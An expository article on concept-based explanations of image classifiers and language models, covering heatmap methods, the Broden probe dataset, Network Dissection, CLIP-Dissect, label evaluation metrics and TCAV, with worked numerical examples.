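# Concept-based explanations learned from a probe dataset

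## Explaining by concepts and explaining by pixels or tokens

A concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network does in terms of properties that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "striped", "bed" or "angry tone". The network's internal values are unlabelled numbers, so researchers run the trained network on a collection of examples in which people have marked the concepts, and search those values for something that varies with each concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) call this collection the probe dataset in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. It usually differs from the training set.

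A concept-based explanation depends on both the network and the probe dataset, and it can be hard to tell which of the two a given explanation describes. Most work on these explanations concerns image classifiers. It developed alongside an older family of explanations, which score the pixels of an image or the words of a text by their effect on the output. Both families start from the same computation.

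### From an input to a logit

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights fixed during training, adds up the products and, in most designs, sets negative results to zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the previous one. The list of numbers a layer computes for an input is the input's activation at that layer, and each coordinate of the list is a unit, or neuron. Many image classifiers are convolutional, which means that a layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each unit, also called a channel, then produces a small map of values, one per location, and a later pooling step adds or averages each map into a single number.

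The last layer computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It multiplies the class's weight vector w with the activation a coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Explanations mostly target the logit, since the probability of "bedroom" can rise merely because the logit of "kitchen" falls. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for using logits to generate images that maximise a class's score.

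A network f can be split at any layer and written as f(x) = h(g(x)), the notation used in *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). The function g takes the input x to its activation at that layer, and h takes the activation to the output. If the split is just before the last layer, h is a weighted sum and statements about it can be exact. If the split is earlier, h contains non-linear layers, and many statements about it hold only approximately.

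In a toy network, the last activation has three units, and the class "bedroom" has weights w = (3, 2, 1) and no bias. If a photograph produces the activation a = (2, 1, 4), its logit for "bedroom" is 3·2 + 2·1 + 1·4 = 12.

### Heatmaps and token scores

Input attribution scores each part of an input by its effect on the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap of the same shape as the input, in which the bright areas affected the output most.

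Fel and colleagues name a method by Simonyan and colleagues as the first of this kind. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that if the class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would measure its importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any particular image. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. Each pixel receives the absolute value of its derivative or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. If a pixel is bright in the resulting map, a small change to it would move the score a lot.

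That is a narrower statement than "this pixel is why the network chose the class", because the derivative describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the image. Fel and colleagues add that the gradients of large vision models are notoriously noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates another defect of fine-grained gradient pictures with a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the pictures for the cat and dog classes are nearly identical.

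*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which avoids this by working from the last convolutional layer. Suppose the network pools each unit's map into one number and feeds these numbers straight into the last layer. The logit is then a sum over units and locations, which can be taken in either order. Summing over units first gives one number per location, w · a(r), where a(r) is the activation at location r. These numbers form the heatmap, and together they make up the logit exactly, apart from any bias.

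In the toy network, let the photograph have four regions, and let pooling add the regional activations together.

| Region | Activation there | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1) | 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole image | (2, 1, 4) | 12 |

The heatmap for "bedroom" is (7, 3, 1, 1). Region 1 supplied more than half of the evidence.

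The price of CAM is a restriction on the network. Zhou and colleagues had to strip the later layers from standard classifiers, put pooling in their place and train the result again, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of classification accuracy. Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju and colleagues take the derivative of the class logit y with respect to each value in unit k's map Aₖ, average these derivatives over the Z locations to get a weight, and combine the maps with the weights:

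αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), and heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).

The ReLU sets negative values to zero because the heatmap is meant to show only evidence for the class. In the toy network, the derivatives are 3, 2 and 1 everywhere, so Grad-CAM reproduces the CAM heatmap. In a network with several layers after the maps, the weights αₖ approximate those layers linearly, and the heatmap need no longer add up to the logit. The advantage over CAM is that Grad-CAM also works, without retraining, on classifiers with fully connected layers, image captioning models and models that answer questions about pictures.

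Both groups tested their heatmaps by drawing a box around the bright area and checking whether it fitted the object. On ImageNet's localisation test, Zhou and colleagues reached a top-5 error of 37.1% (the share of images for which none of five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box) with a network trained without boxes. AlexNet, trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%. For the VGG-16 classifier, Selvaraju and colleagues report a top-1 error of 56.51% with Grad-CAM and 61.12% with plain gradients. These are good results for finding objects, but they are only indirect evidence of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the network computes. If a classifier recognised hens by the head alone, a faithful heatmap would highlight only the head, and it would score worse on the benchmark for missing the body. The CAM heatmaps for "hen" do concentrate on the head.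 A more direct check is occlusion, which means covering a patch of the image and recording how far the score drops. In the cat-and-dog photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave a very similar picture to occlusion with a small fraction of the computation.

The same ideas apply to language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and outputs a logit for every possible next token. Token attribution scores the input tokens by their effect on one of those outputs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several attribution methods on six models. Input-times-gradient multiplies each token's vector, element by element, by the gradient of the chosen output. Occlusion masks or replaces a token and measures the change in the output, so it doesn't need the model's gradients. Surrogate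 methods fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around the prompt and use its coefficients as the scores. Grad-ELLM, proposed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), resembles Grad-CAM in its overall design. It uses gradients to measure the importance of each channel and attention values to measure the importance of each token, and it repeats the calculation for every token generated.

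Researchers usually test such scores by deleting or keeping the high-scoring tokens and checking how the output changes. The result depends on how much text remains, so the Grad-ELLM paper compares methods only at the same level of retained text. Even then, some methods identify a small set of tokens that is enough to produce the output, while others give high scores to nearly every token.

### What a heatmap leaves open

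A perfectly faithful heatmap, such as CAM's in the toy network, shows where the evidence came from but not what the network recognised there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give clear examples in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, the heatmap highlights the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or both were decisive. It is hardly even specific to the species, since heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body. In a model that predicts age from faces, the heatmaps for three people all highlight the eyes. Using their own method, which follows the evidence through individual units, the researchers concluded that large irides and round eyes had put the first person in the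 3–7 group, that a visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows had put the second in the 25–32 group, and that heavy wrinkles around the eyes had done much to put the third above 60.

This gap matters more when the model makes a mistake. Fel and colleagues show a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a standard ImageNet classifier labels "shovel". The heatmap marks an area of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. Their analysis of the internal features suggests that the classifier responded to something like "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and something like "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow from a drive.

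Even with a sharper heatmap, the viewer has to name the concept. Selvaraju and colleagues combine Grad-CAM with a fine-grained gradient picture, and for the class "tiger cat" the combined image highlights the cat's markings. One viewer might call them "stripes" and another "orange fur" or "high contrast", and the heatmap does not show which description matches what the model used. Token scores have a similar problem, even though each token is already a word or part of one. A high score on "great" in "great, another delay" does not show whether the model detected praise, sarcasm or an angry tone.

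A second limit of heatmaps is that each is a local explanation, meaning that it accounts for only one prediction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, imagine two pictures of cats, with the ears brighter in one heatmap than in the other, and ask how important ears are for the class "cat". To answer, a person would have to go through the pictures one by one and judge each by eye. Heatmaps also don't let the person choose which concept to test. Kim and colleagues and Ramaswamy and colleagues call explanations of a whole class or a whole model global. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, divide more finely and call an explanation of a class or a concept "semi-local". This distinction is fair, because an explanation of how a network treats zebras leaves most of the network's behavior unexplained.

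People may also misread heatmaps. In a test by Kim and colleagues, participants identified the more important of two cues 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They also cite work in which heatmaps from a network with random weights resembled those from the trained network. These problems belong to particular methods, and better methods might fix them. However, no improvement in scoring pixels can name what the highlighted pixels show.

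### The common recipe

Look again at the toy logit. CAM summed over units first and kept the regions apart. Summing over regions first gives the units' contributions, 6, 2 and 4, which add up to the same 12. That division is exact as well, and it concerns the features the network computed instead of places in the photograph. Its drawback is that nobody knows what units 1, 2 and 3 stand for. Concept methods try to supply the missing names, and those that use a labelled probe dataset proceed in much the same way:

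1. Choose a layer, which fixes g and h.
2. Run the probe dataset through g and store each example's activation beside its concept labels.
3. Find the concept in the activations. One way is to search the units for one whose responses coincide with the label. The other is to train a simple classifier to tell the activations of examples that have the concept from those of examples that lack it.
4. Use the result to label a unit, to test a class, or to decompose a prediction.

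The concept classifier in step 3 is usually linear. It computes v · a plus a constant and classifies the concept as present when the total is above zero. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the examples that have the concept. It serves as the concept direction, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector. For some concepts they used 30 pictures from an image search, so a few dozen examples can be enough.

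Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (with the letters g and h exchanged). A concept is a function that gives every input a value between 0 and 1. Detecting a concept means finding a function of the activation whose values are close to the concept's. Matching a unit and fitting a direction are two ways to look for such a function. Kůr and colleagues distinguish detection from discovery, in which a method finds recurring patterns in the activations without labels and people then name the patterns.

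Suppose the probe dataset yields two directions in the toy network, bed = (1, 0, 0) and lamp = (0.6, 0.8, 0), both of length 1. The bed direction coincides with unit 1, so a search over single units would have found it. The lamp direction combines units 1 and 2, so no single unit represents it. The two directions overlap, so an activation that moves towards "bed" also moves partly towards "lamp". Neither direction has a component along unit 3.

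Step 4 can produce three quite different kinds of statement, and it is easy to read more into one of them than it contains.

A label is a statement about a unit, for example "unit 1 responds to beds". It depends only on g and the probe dataset, not on h, so a unit can have a good label and still have no influence on the class that interests the reader.

A test measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "zebra" to "striped" in Kim and colleagues' example. The sensitivity is the rate at which the class's logit rises when the activation is nudged along the concept direction. This calculation uses h, but each test covers only one concept, and the results for different concepts need not add up to any particular total.

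A decomposition expresses a whole score as the sum of one part per concept and a residual for whatever the concepts don't cover. In the toy example, it divides the logit of 12 among bed, lamp and a residual, whereas the heatmap divided it among four regions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues print an explanation that looks like a decomposition, for a picture that a scene classifier calls a bedroom. It begins +4.2 bed, −1.5 coffee-table, +1.3 sky, −1.3 sofa, and continues through 37 concepts. The coefficients come from a regression that predicts the network's output from the concept labels people gave the pictures, without using the network's activations. The sum therefore describes an imitation of the network and does not show whether the network itself computes anything like "sky" on the way to "bedroom".

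In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) sort the field's explanations similarly. Their "node-concept association" corresponds to the label, and their "class-concept relation" covers both tests and decompositions. They add concept visualisation, which highlights the parts of an input that best represent a concept. For named concepts, this closely resembles an ordinary heatmap, with the concept replacing the class.

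A concept method of this kind needs labelled examples of every concept it will mention, whereas a heatmap needs only the network and the input it explains. Fel and colleagues regard this need as a severe practical restriction. Achtibat and colleagues object that it limits exploration, because a user can test only for the concepts someone thought to label, while a heatmap may highlight something nobody expected. This objection has considerable merit, because if the network relies on a feature that has no label, a labelling method will miss it and no test will check for it. A decomposition can at least register the feature in the residual, without naming it. Another disadvantage is that explanations of the same network change with the choice of probe dataset.

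### Broden

For images, the probe dataset is very often Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced to provide examples of a wide range of visual concepts. *CE-FAM* (2025), a concept-based method, still describes Broden as widely used in this research.

Broden combines five existing datasets, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) list in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*: ADE (or ADE20k) for scenes, objects and parts; Pascal-Context for objects; Pascal-Part for parts; OpenSurfaces for materials; and the Describable Textures Dataset. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records, for example, which pixels belong to a lamp. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. An automatic procedure also gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

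To combine five vocabularies into one, the researchers merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general synonyms such as "machine" for "car". They also left out labels with fewer than ten examples. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labeled "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black" in Broden.

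*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reports that the probe dataset has 1,197 concepts on 63,305 images. These include 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, which add up to 1,376, presumably because some words occur in more than one category. A colour has 59,250 sample images on average, an object 491 and a scene 38. The concept direction for a typical scene is therefore based on far fewer images than the one for a typical object, although both appear in an explanation simply as a word.

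Broden's vocabulary also limits what a method can find. If a unit responds to something people would recognise but Broden does not name, the unit scores badly, as the dataset's makers point out.

Ramaswamy and colleagues use the ADE20k part of Broden, with 19,733 images, and the Pascal part, with 10,103, as separate probe datasets. They count the Pascal collections as one source. Both datasets have labels for objects and parts, and many of the labels are the same.

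## Network Dissection: naming what single units respond to

The simplest use of Broden is to check whether any single unit of a network already behaves like one of Broden's concepts. *Network Dissection* did this for the convolutional units of a range of image classifiers. It gave each unit at most one word, such as "lamp", with a score for how well the word fits.

### From activation maps to a label

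To label unit k, the researchers work from the map of values it produces for each image:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect unit k's values at all locations of all its maps.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's annotation by interpolating between neighbouring values, and mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. These pixels are the unit's mask, Mₖ.
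4. Compare the unit's masks with the annotated masks L of every concept c, and compute the intersection over union (IoU), with both sums running over the images: IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L|.
5. Take the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label, and accept it if the IoU is above 0.04.

The sums exclude images that have no labels in the concept's category, because an image labeled only for texture may well contain an unlabeled lamp.

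Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 4,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union has 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/4,600 = 0.087, more than twice the required score. But 600 of the 1,000 pixels where the unit responds most strongly lie outside any lamp, and the masks miss nine tenths of the lamp pixels.

A label that only just passes can be much worse. With the same two areas, an overlap of 193 pixels is enough, even though four fifths of the unit's strongest responses then fall outside the lamps. If lamps covered only 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough.

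Still, a match like this is very unlikely to be an accident. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are 200,000 pixels, and lamps fill 2% of them. If the unit's activation were unrelated to lamps, about 20 of its 1,000 pixels would fall on them, for an IoU of 0.004. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore decent evidence that a unit responds to lamps more than chance would explain, but very poor evidence that it is a lamp detector, even though the researchers call every unit above the threshold a "detector". They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a single unit's label.

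The 0.5% rule also limits how high a unit can score. A mask of 1,000 pixels can cover at most a quarter of 4,000 lamp pixels, so no unit could score above 0.25 in this example. If a concept fills more than an eighth of the pixels and a unit's mask fills 0.5%, the maximum score is below 0.04, and the unit can't receive that label however well it tracks the concept. Zhou and colleagues varied the cut-off and found that a looser one assigns more units to colours, textures and large regions, while a tighter one finds fewer objects. The limit on scores probably explains some of this. They also show two units that respond selectively to paintings and to horses at the 0.5% level, but whose best label at looser cut-offs is "brown". The accepted label therefore describes a unit's most extreme responses, and another word may fit its ordinary responses better.

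### Which units earn labels

*Network Dissection* compared its labels with human judgement on an AlexNet trained to recognise places. AlexNet is an early, fairly small classifier with five convolutional layers. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covers only units that people had already managed to describe. The table shows the results and the breakdown by type that Zhou and colleagues added.

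| Layer | Units people could describe | Of these, colours and textures | Of these, objects | Human description accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

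The early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and the last layer mostly to objects. The automatic labels are also best in the last layer. In the first layer they convince raters only a minority of the time, which the researchers attribute to Broden's limited stock of low-level words. Sometimes the human and automatic labels describe the same pattern at different levels. People described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but its automatic label was "crosswalk". They described another as "windows", and its automatic label was "chequered". The human description of the first unit would better predict how it responds to a window blind.

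*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) counts the concepts that units match in VGG-16, a deeper network trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer match 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier match 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The training data had scene labels such as "kitchen" but no object labels, so the network developed its object units without being trained to detect objects. It plausibly did so because objects are useful evidence about scenes.

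Zhou and colleagues rank architectures by the number of different concepts that units in the last convolutional layer match. ResNet comes first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concede that this count may favour large networks, and when they divide it by the number of units in the layer, VGG comes first. Networks trained on places have more labelled units than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, have many texture units and few object units. A network that learns to colour in grey images has almost no colour units, as expected given that its input has no colour. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, considerably lowered the number of different concepts matched, while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% against 50.0%).

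Zhou and colleagues also tracked how the labels changed when they retrained an object classifier on places. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their label. One of the others changed from white dogs to waterfalls. When a unit's label changed, the old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture, and this unit might have responded to something white and ragged throughout, even though the best available label changed.

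Unit labels can also help explain a single prediction. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier of human actions on ResNet activations, multiplied each unit's activation by the class weight, and listed the units with the largest products. For a picture classified as "fishing", the top units were labeled person, tree, river and water. For a gardening picture misclassified as "cutting vegetables", the second unit on the list was labeled table but had responded to the ground. The products are exact contributions to the score, like the 6, 2 and 4 in the toy network, but interpreting that unit's contribution as evidence of a table depends on its label being accurate.

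### The rotation test

A unit is one axis of the activation space, and it isn't obvious that these axes should be meaningful. Earlier work had found no difference in interpretability between single high-level units and random linear combinations of them. If that were right, researchers could label any set of directions about as successfully as the units, and a unit's label would not be evidence that the unit itself is special.

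*Network Dissection* tested this by taking the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the places AlexNet and multiplying their activations by a random rotation matrix Q. Each coordinate of the result mixes all 256 original units. The rotation destroys no information, because the rest of the network could undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q. The paper then labelled the 256 new coordinates with Broden in the usual way and found 80% fewer different concepts than among the original units. With partial rotations, the number of concepts fell gradually as the rotation grew.

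Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of nameable units fell in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations in practice, they reset and retrained the top layers of a places classifier. Its accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore be equally accurate with or without nameable units, so its accuracy does not indicate how many it has.

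Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, suggest that the unit axes are special because of the ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. The ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0). Rotating the two vectors by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), which the ReLU maps to (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No matrix applied after the ReLU could reproduce the effect of this rotation, because it would have to turn (1, 0) into two different vectors. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only invertible matrices whose effect before the ReLU can be reproduced by a matrix after it are those that reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors. The ReLU thus treats the unit axes differently from all other directions. In a layer without such a function, there is no comparable reason for the unit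 axes to be special.

Their experiment is consistent with this. In a standard ResNet-50, the share of units with labels fell under rotation, as in AlexNet. When they trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each residual block (a group of layers whose input the network adds back to their output), the share stayed constant. It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer architecture that also lacks an activation function at that point. The last two networks also had far fewer labelled units before rotation. The 2017 finding is solid for the networks it covered, but it does not justify interpreting single units in every architecture.

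### Several units for one concept, several words for one unit

Network Dissection pairs one unit with one word, which assumes that a concept has its own unit and that one word is enough to describe a unit. There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

The toy network represents "lamp" as a mixture of two units, so a search over single units would find at best a mediocre match. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly. *Net2Vec* (2018) addresses this. For each concept, it learns a weight for every unit in a layer so that the weighted sum of the units' maps matches the concept's mask as closely as possible. These weights form a concept direction. In most cases a concept needed several units, and many units helped to encode more than one concept. *Net2Vec* also argues that focusing on extreme responses favours easily interpreted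 cases, which may not represent a layer's average behaviour.

This is consistent with the rotation test, in which mixing the units made things worse, because that test used random mixtures, while *Net2Vec* looks for the best mixture for a given concept. Single units can be better than random mixtures and worse than well-chosen ones. Some of the advantage is automatic, because a single unit is a mixture in which every other weight is zero, so the best mixture fits the images used for the search at least as well as the best unit does. Only its performance on other images is informative. Even good performance there would show that the concept can be read off the layer, but not that later layers use the same mixture.

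The second assumption fails for units like one in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs. Zhou and colleagues describe it as having generalised, but under Broden's labels it can only be called a horse unit or a dog unit. In 2020, Mu and Andreas replaced the single word with a logical formula, an approach known as compositional explanation. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) gives the example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" and reports that such formulas reach a higher IoU than single concepts.

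The lamp numbers illustrate why if we replace "lamp" with "water". The unit has 1,000 active pixels, water covers 4,000, and the two overlap on 400. Suppose 2,500 of the water pixels are blue, but only 50 of these are in the overlap. The formula "water AND NOT blue" then covers 1,500 pixels and shares 350 with the unit, for an IoU of 350/2,150 = 0.163, nearly twice the 0.087 of "water" alone.

Like mixtures, formulas have a built-in advantage over single words, because every single word is also a formula. They can also be hard to interpret. "Water OR river" might describe a unit that responds to two different things, or it might only reflect that annotators wrote "water" on one picture and "river" on the next.

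### CLIP-Dissect: labels without annotations

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, labels units without annotated images. It uses CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space, where a picture of a lamp should lie close to the word "lamp". As Lee and colleagues describe the method, it first runs images through the network under study and selects those that activate a given unit most strongly. CLIP then measures how similar these images are to each entry in a word list, and the best match becomes the unit's label. Oikarinen and Weng used a list of the 20,000 most common English words, many times the size of Broden's vocabulary.

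This largely removes the vocabulary problem, because adding a concept only requires adding a word to the list, whereas adding one to Broden means outlining it in pictures. However, CLIP scores an image as a whole, so if a unit's top images are all bedrooms, it is hard to tell whether the unit responds to the bed, the lamp or the wallpaper. Network Dissection's masks can separate these. The labels also depend on CLIP as well as the network being studied. If CLIP confuses two kinds of bird, the labels will too, and nothing in the output would reveal which network was at fault. The choice of images still matters, because a unit that responds to tractors won't get the label "tractor" if the collection has no images of them.

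### Evaluating the labels

Papers score unit labels in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether a newer method is better or just uses a more lenient score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores, writing each as a function of two lists, one with the unit's activation on every input and one recording whether the concept is present there. The label then works as a prediction of when the unit is active. Recall is the share of active inputs that have the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept on which the unit is active. In the lamp example, counted in pixels, recall is 400/1,000 = 0.4 and precision is 400/4,000 = 0.1.

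Their example is a unit that is active exactly when a picture shows a pet. The six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, IoU is the only one of the three measures that picks out "pet" as the right label, because "animal" has the same recall and "dog" and "cat" have the same precision.

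Oikarinen and colleagues use two sanity checks to test scores that measure how well a concept fits a unit. Both start with a concept that fits the unit well. The first deletes a random half of the concept's labels, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The second adds labels to random inputs until the concept is twice as common, to imitate a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. They ran the checks on image and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units every time.

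IoU passed, falling for 93.6% of the real units when labels were missing and for 99.8% when extra labels were added. Recall never fell when labels were added, and precision fell for only 46% of units when labels were missing. Accuracy did badly on both checks because most concepts are rare, so it depends mainly on the many inputs where the concept is absent and the unit inactive, and these hardly change. The only other measures that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (a close relative of IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

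The failure of recall affects older results, because raters who see only the images or patches that most activate a unit are in effect measuring recall. Oikarinen and colleagues place the human evaluations of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect in this group, with small differences. Raters would accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, since every patch they saw would show an animal. The 71% acceptance in AlexNet's last layer therefore does not rule out labels that are too broad.

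Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the metrics on units whose correct label is known, such as a classifier's output units, each of which stands for one class. With each metric, they scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how reliably the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867 and the area under the precision-recall curve at 0.841. IoU reached 0.814 and recall 0.672. A slightly different version of the CLIP-Dissect score reached 0.800, and whether it passed the sanity checks depended on its settings.

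The researchers attribute IoU's middling result to two problems. IoU reduces each activation to "high" or "not high", which loses information that correlation keeps, and no single cut-off suits all units. The painting and horse units fit this explanation, since their best labels changed with the cut-off. IoU may do even worse in Network Dissection, which fixes the cut-off at 0.5%, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues tuned it on a small sample of units. It is also uncertain how far results from output units apply to hidden units, because training pushes each output unit, but not each hidden unit, towards one nameable class.

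Oikarinen and colleagues add that the images used to evaluate a label should be different from those used to choose it. Network Dissection picks the best of more than a thousand concepts and reports its IoU on the same images, so the score is somewhat too high. The effect should be small for colours, which have plenty of sample images, but could be considerable for scenes, where there are so many candidates with so few images each that one may score highest by luck.

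## TCAV: how sensitive a class is to a chosen concept

Unlike a unit's label, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from Kim and colleagues, takes the later layers into account. A user chooses a concept and a class, such as "striped" and "zebra", and TCAV estimates how many zebra pictures would have a higher zebra logit if their activations moved slightly towards "striped".

### From example pictures to a score

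For "striped" and "zebra", the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, which need not include any zebras, and a batch of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer. For a convolutional layer, string the maps of all the units together into one long vector.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations.
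4. Scale the concept direction, the perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, to length 1 and call it v.
5. For each zebra picture x, compute the sensitivity S(x), the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activation moves along v.
6. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

With the network split into g and h as before, and h giving only the zebra logit, the sensitivity is

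S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(g(x) + εv) − h(g(x))] / ε = ∇h(g(x)) · v.

One backward pass from the logit to the chosen layer gives the gradient ∇h, which has one derivative for each coordinate of the activation. Computing a pixel heatmap continues this pass back to the image. TCAV stops at the layer and takes the dot product of the gradient with v, which gives a single number. The movement along v is a calculation on activations and doesn't involve adding stripes to an image. The altered activation may not match any possible image.

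The sensitivity can differ from picture to picture. Suppose a layer has two units, the striped direction is (1, 0), and the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as 3·ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 2) − a₁. When a₁ + a₂ is above 2, the logit rises by 3 − 1 = 2 per unit of movement along the striped direction. When the sum is below 2, the ReLU outputs zero and the logit falls by 1 per unit. If the sum is above 2 for eight of ten zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. If unit 2 responded to horse-like shapes, more stripes would raise the zebra logit only when stripes and horse shape together were strong enough.

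A TCAV score near 1 means the concept raises the logit for nearly all pictures of the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Either result holds only for the layer the activations came from. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that directions for the same concept in two layers may have different effects on the output.

### The significance test

Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless directions by repeating the training many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They halve the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple tests and discard any concept that fails. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, for example, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed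 the test.

Other researchers have used far fewer repetitions. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, computed 30 directions per concept, and *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) used 20 sets of negative examples.

The t-test can pass meaningless concepts, because only the random pictures change between runs. Suppose someone takes 30 random pictures, calls them a concept, and compares them with 30 new random pictures in each run. Assume for simplicity that the class logit is a weighted sum of the activations, and that the direction runs from the mean activation of the new pictures to the mean activation of the fixed ones. The sensitivity is then positive whenever the fixed batch has a higher average logit than the new batch. Over 500 runs, the average TCAV score is the share of new batches with a lower average logit than the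 fixed one. Because the fixed batch is also random, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs and a threshold of 0.025, the t-test treats any average more than about 0.05 away from 0.5 as significant, so roughly nine in ten of these meaningless concepts would pass.

The proportion will differ for other classifiers and for non-linear later layers, but the cause is the same. A stable direction depends on the particular pictures collected, and it needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise in them. A stricter check would treat many random batches as concepts and accept a real concept only if its scores differ clearly from the random ones. Even then, the direction might capture something other than "striped" that the striped pictures share.

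### Relative TCAV

Directions for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, usually overlap considerably. Relative TCAV uses this overlap to make finer comparisons. The classifier's negative examples are pictures of rival concepts instead of random pictures. For example, the direction for "striped" might come from a classifier that separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. This direction leaves out much of what the textures have in common.

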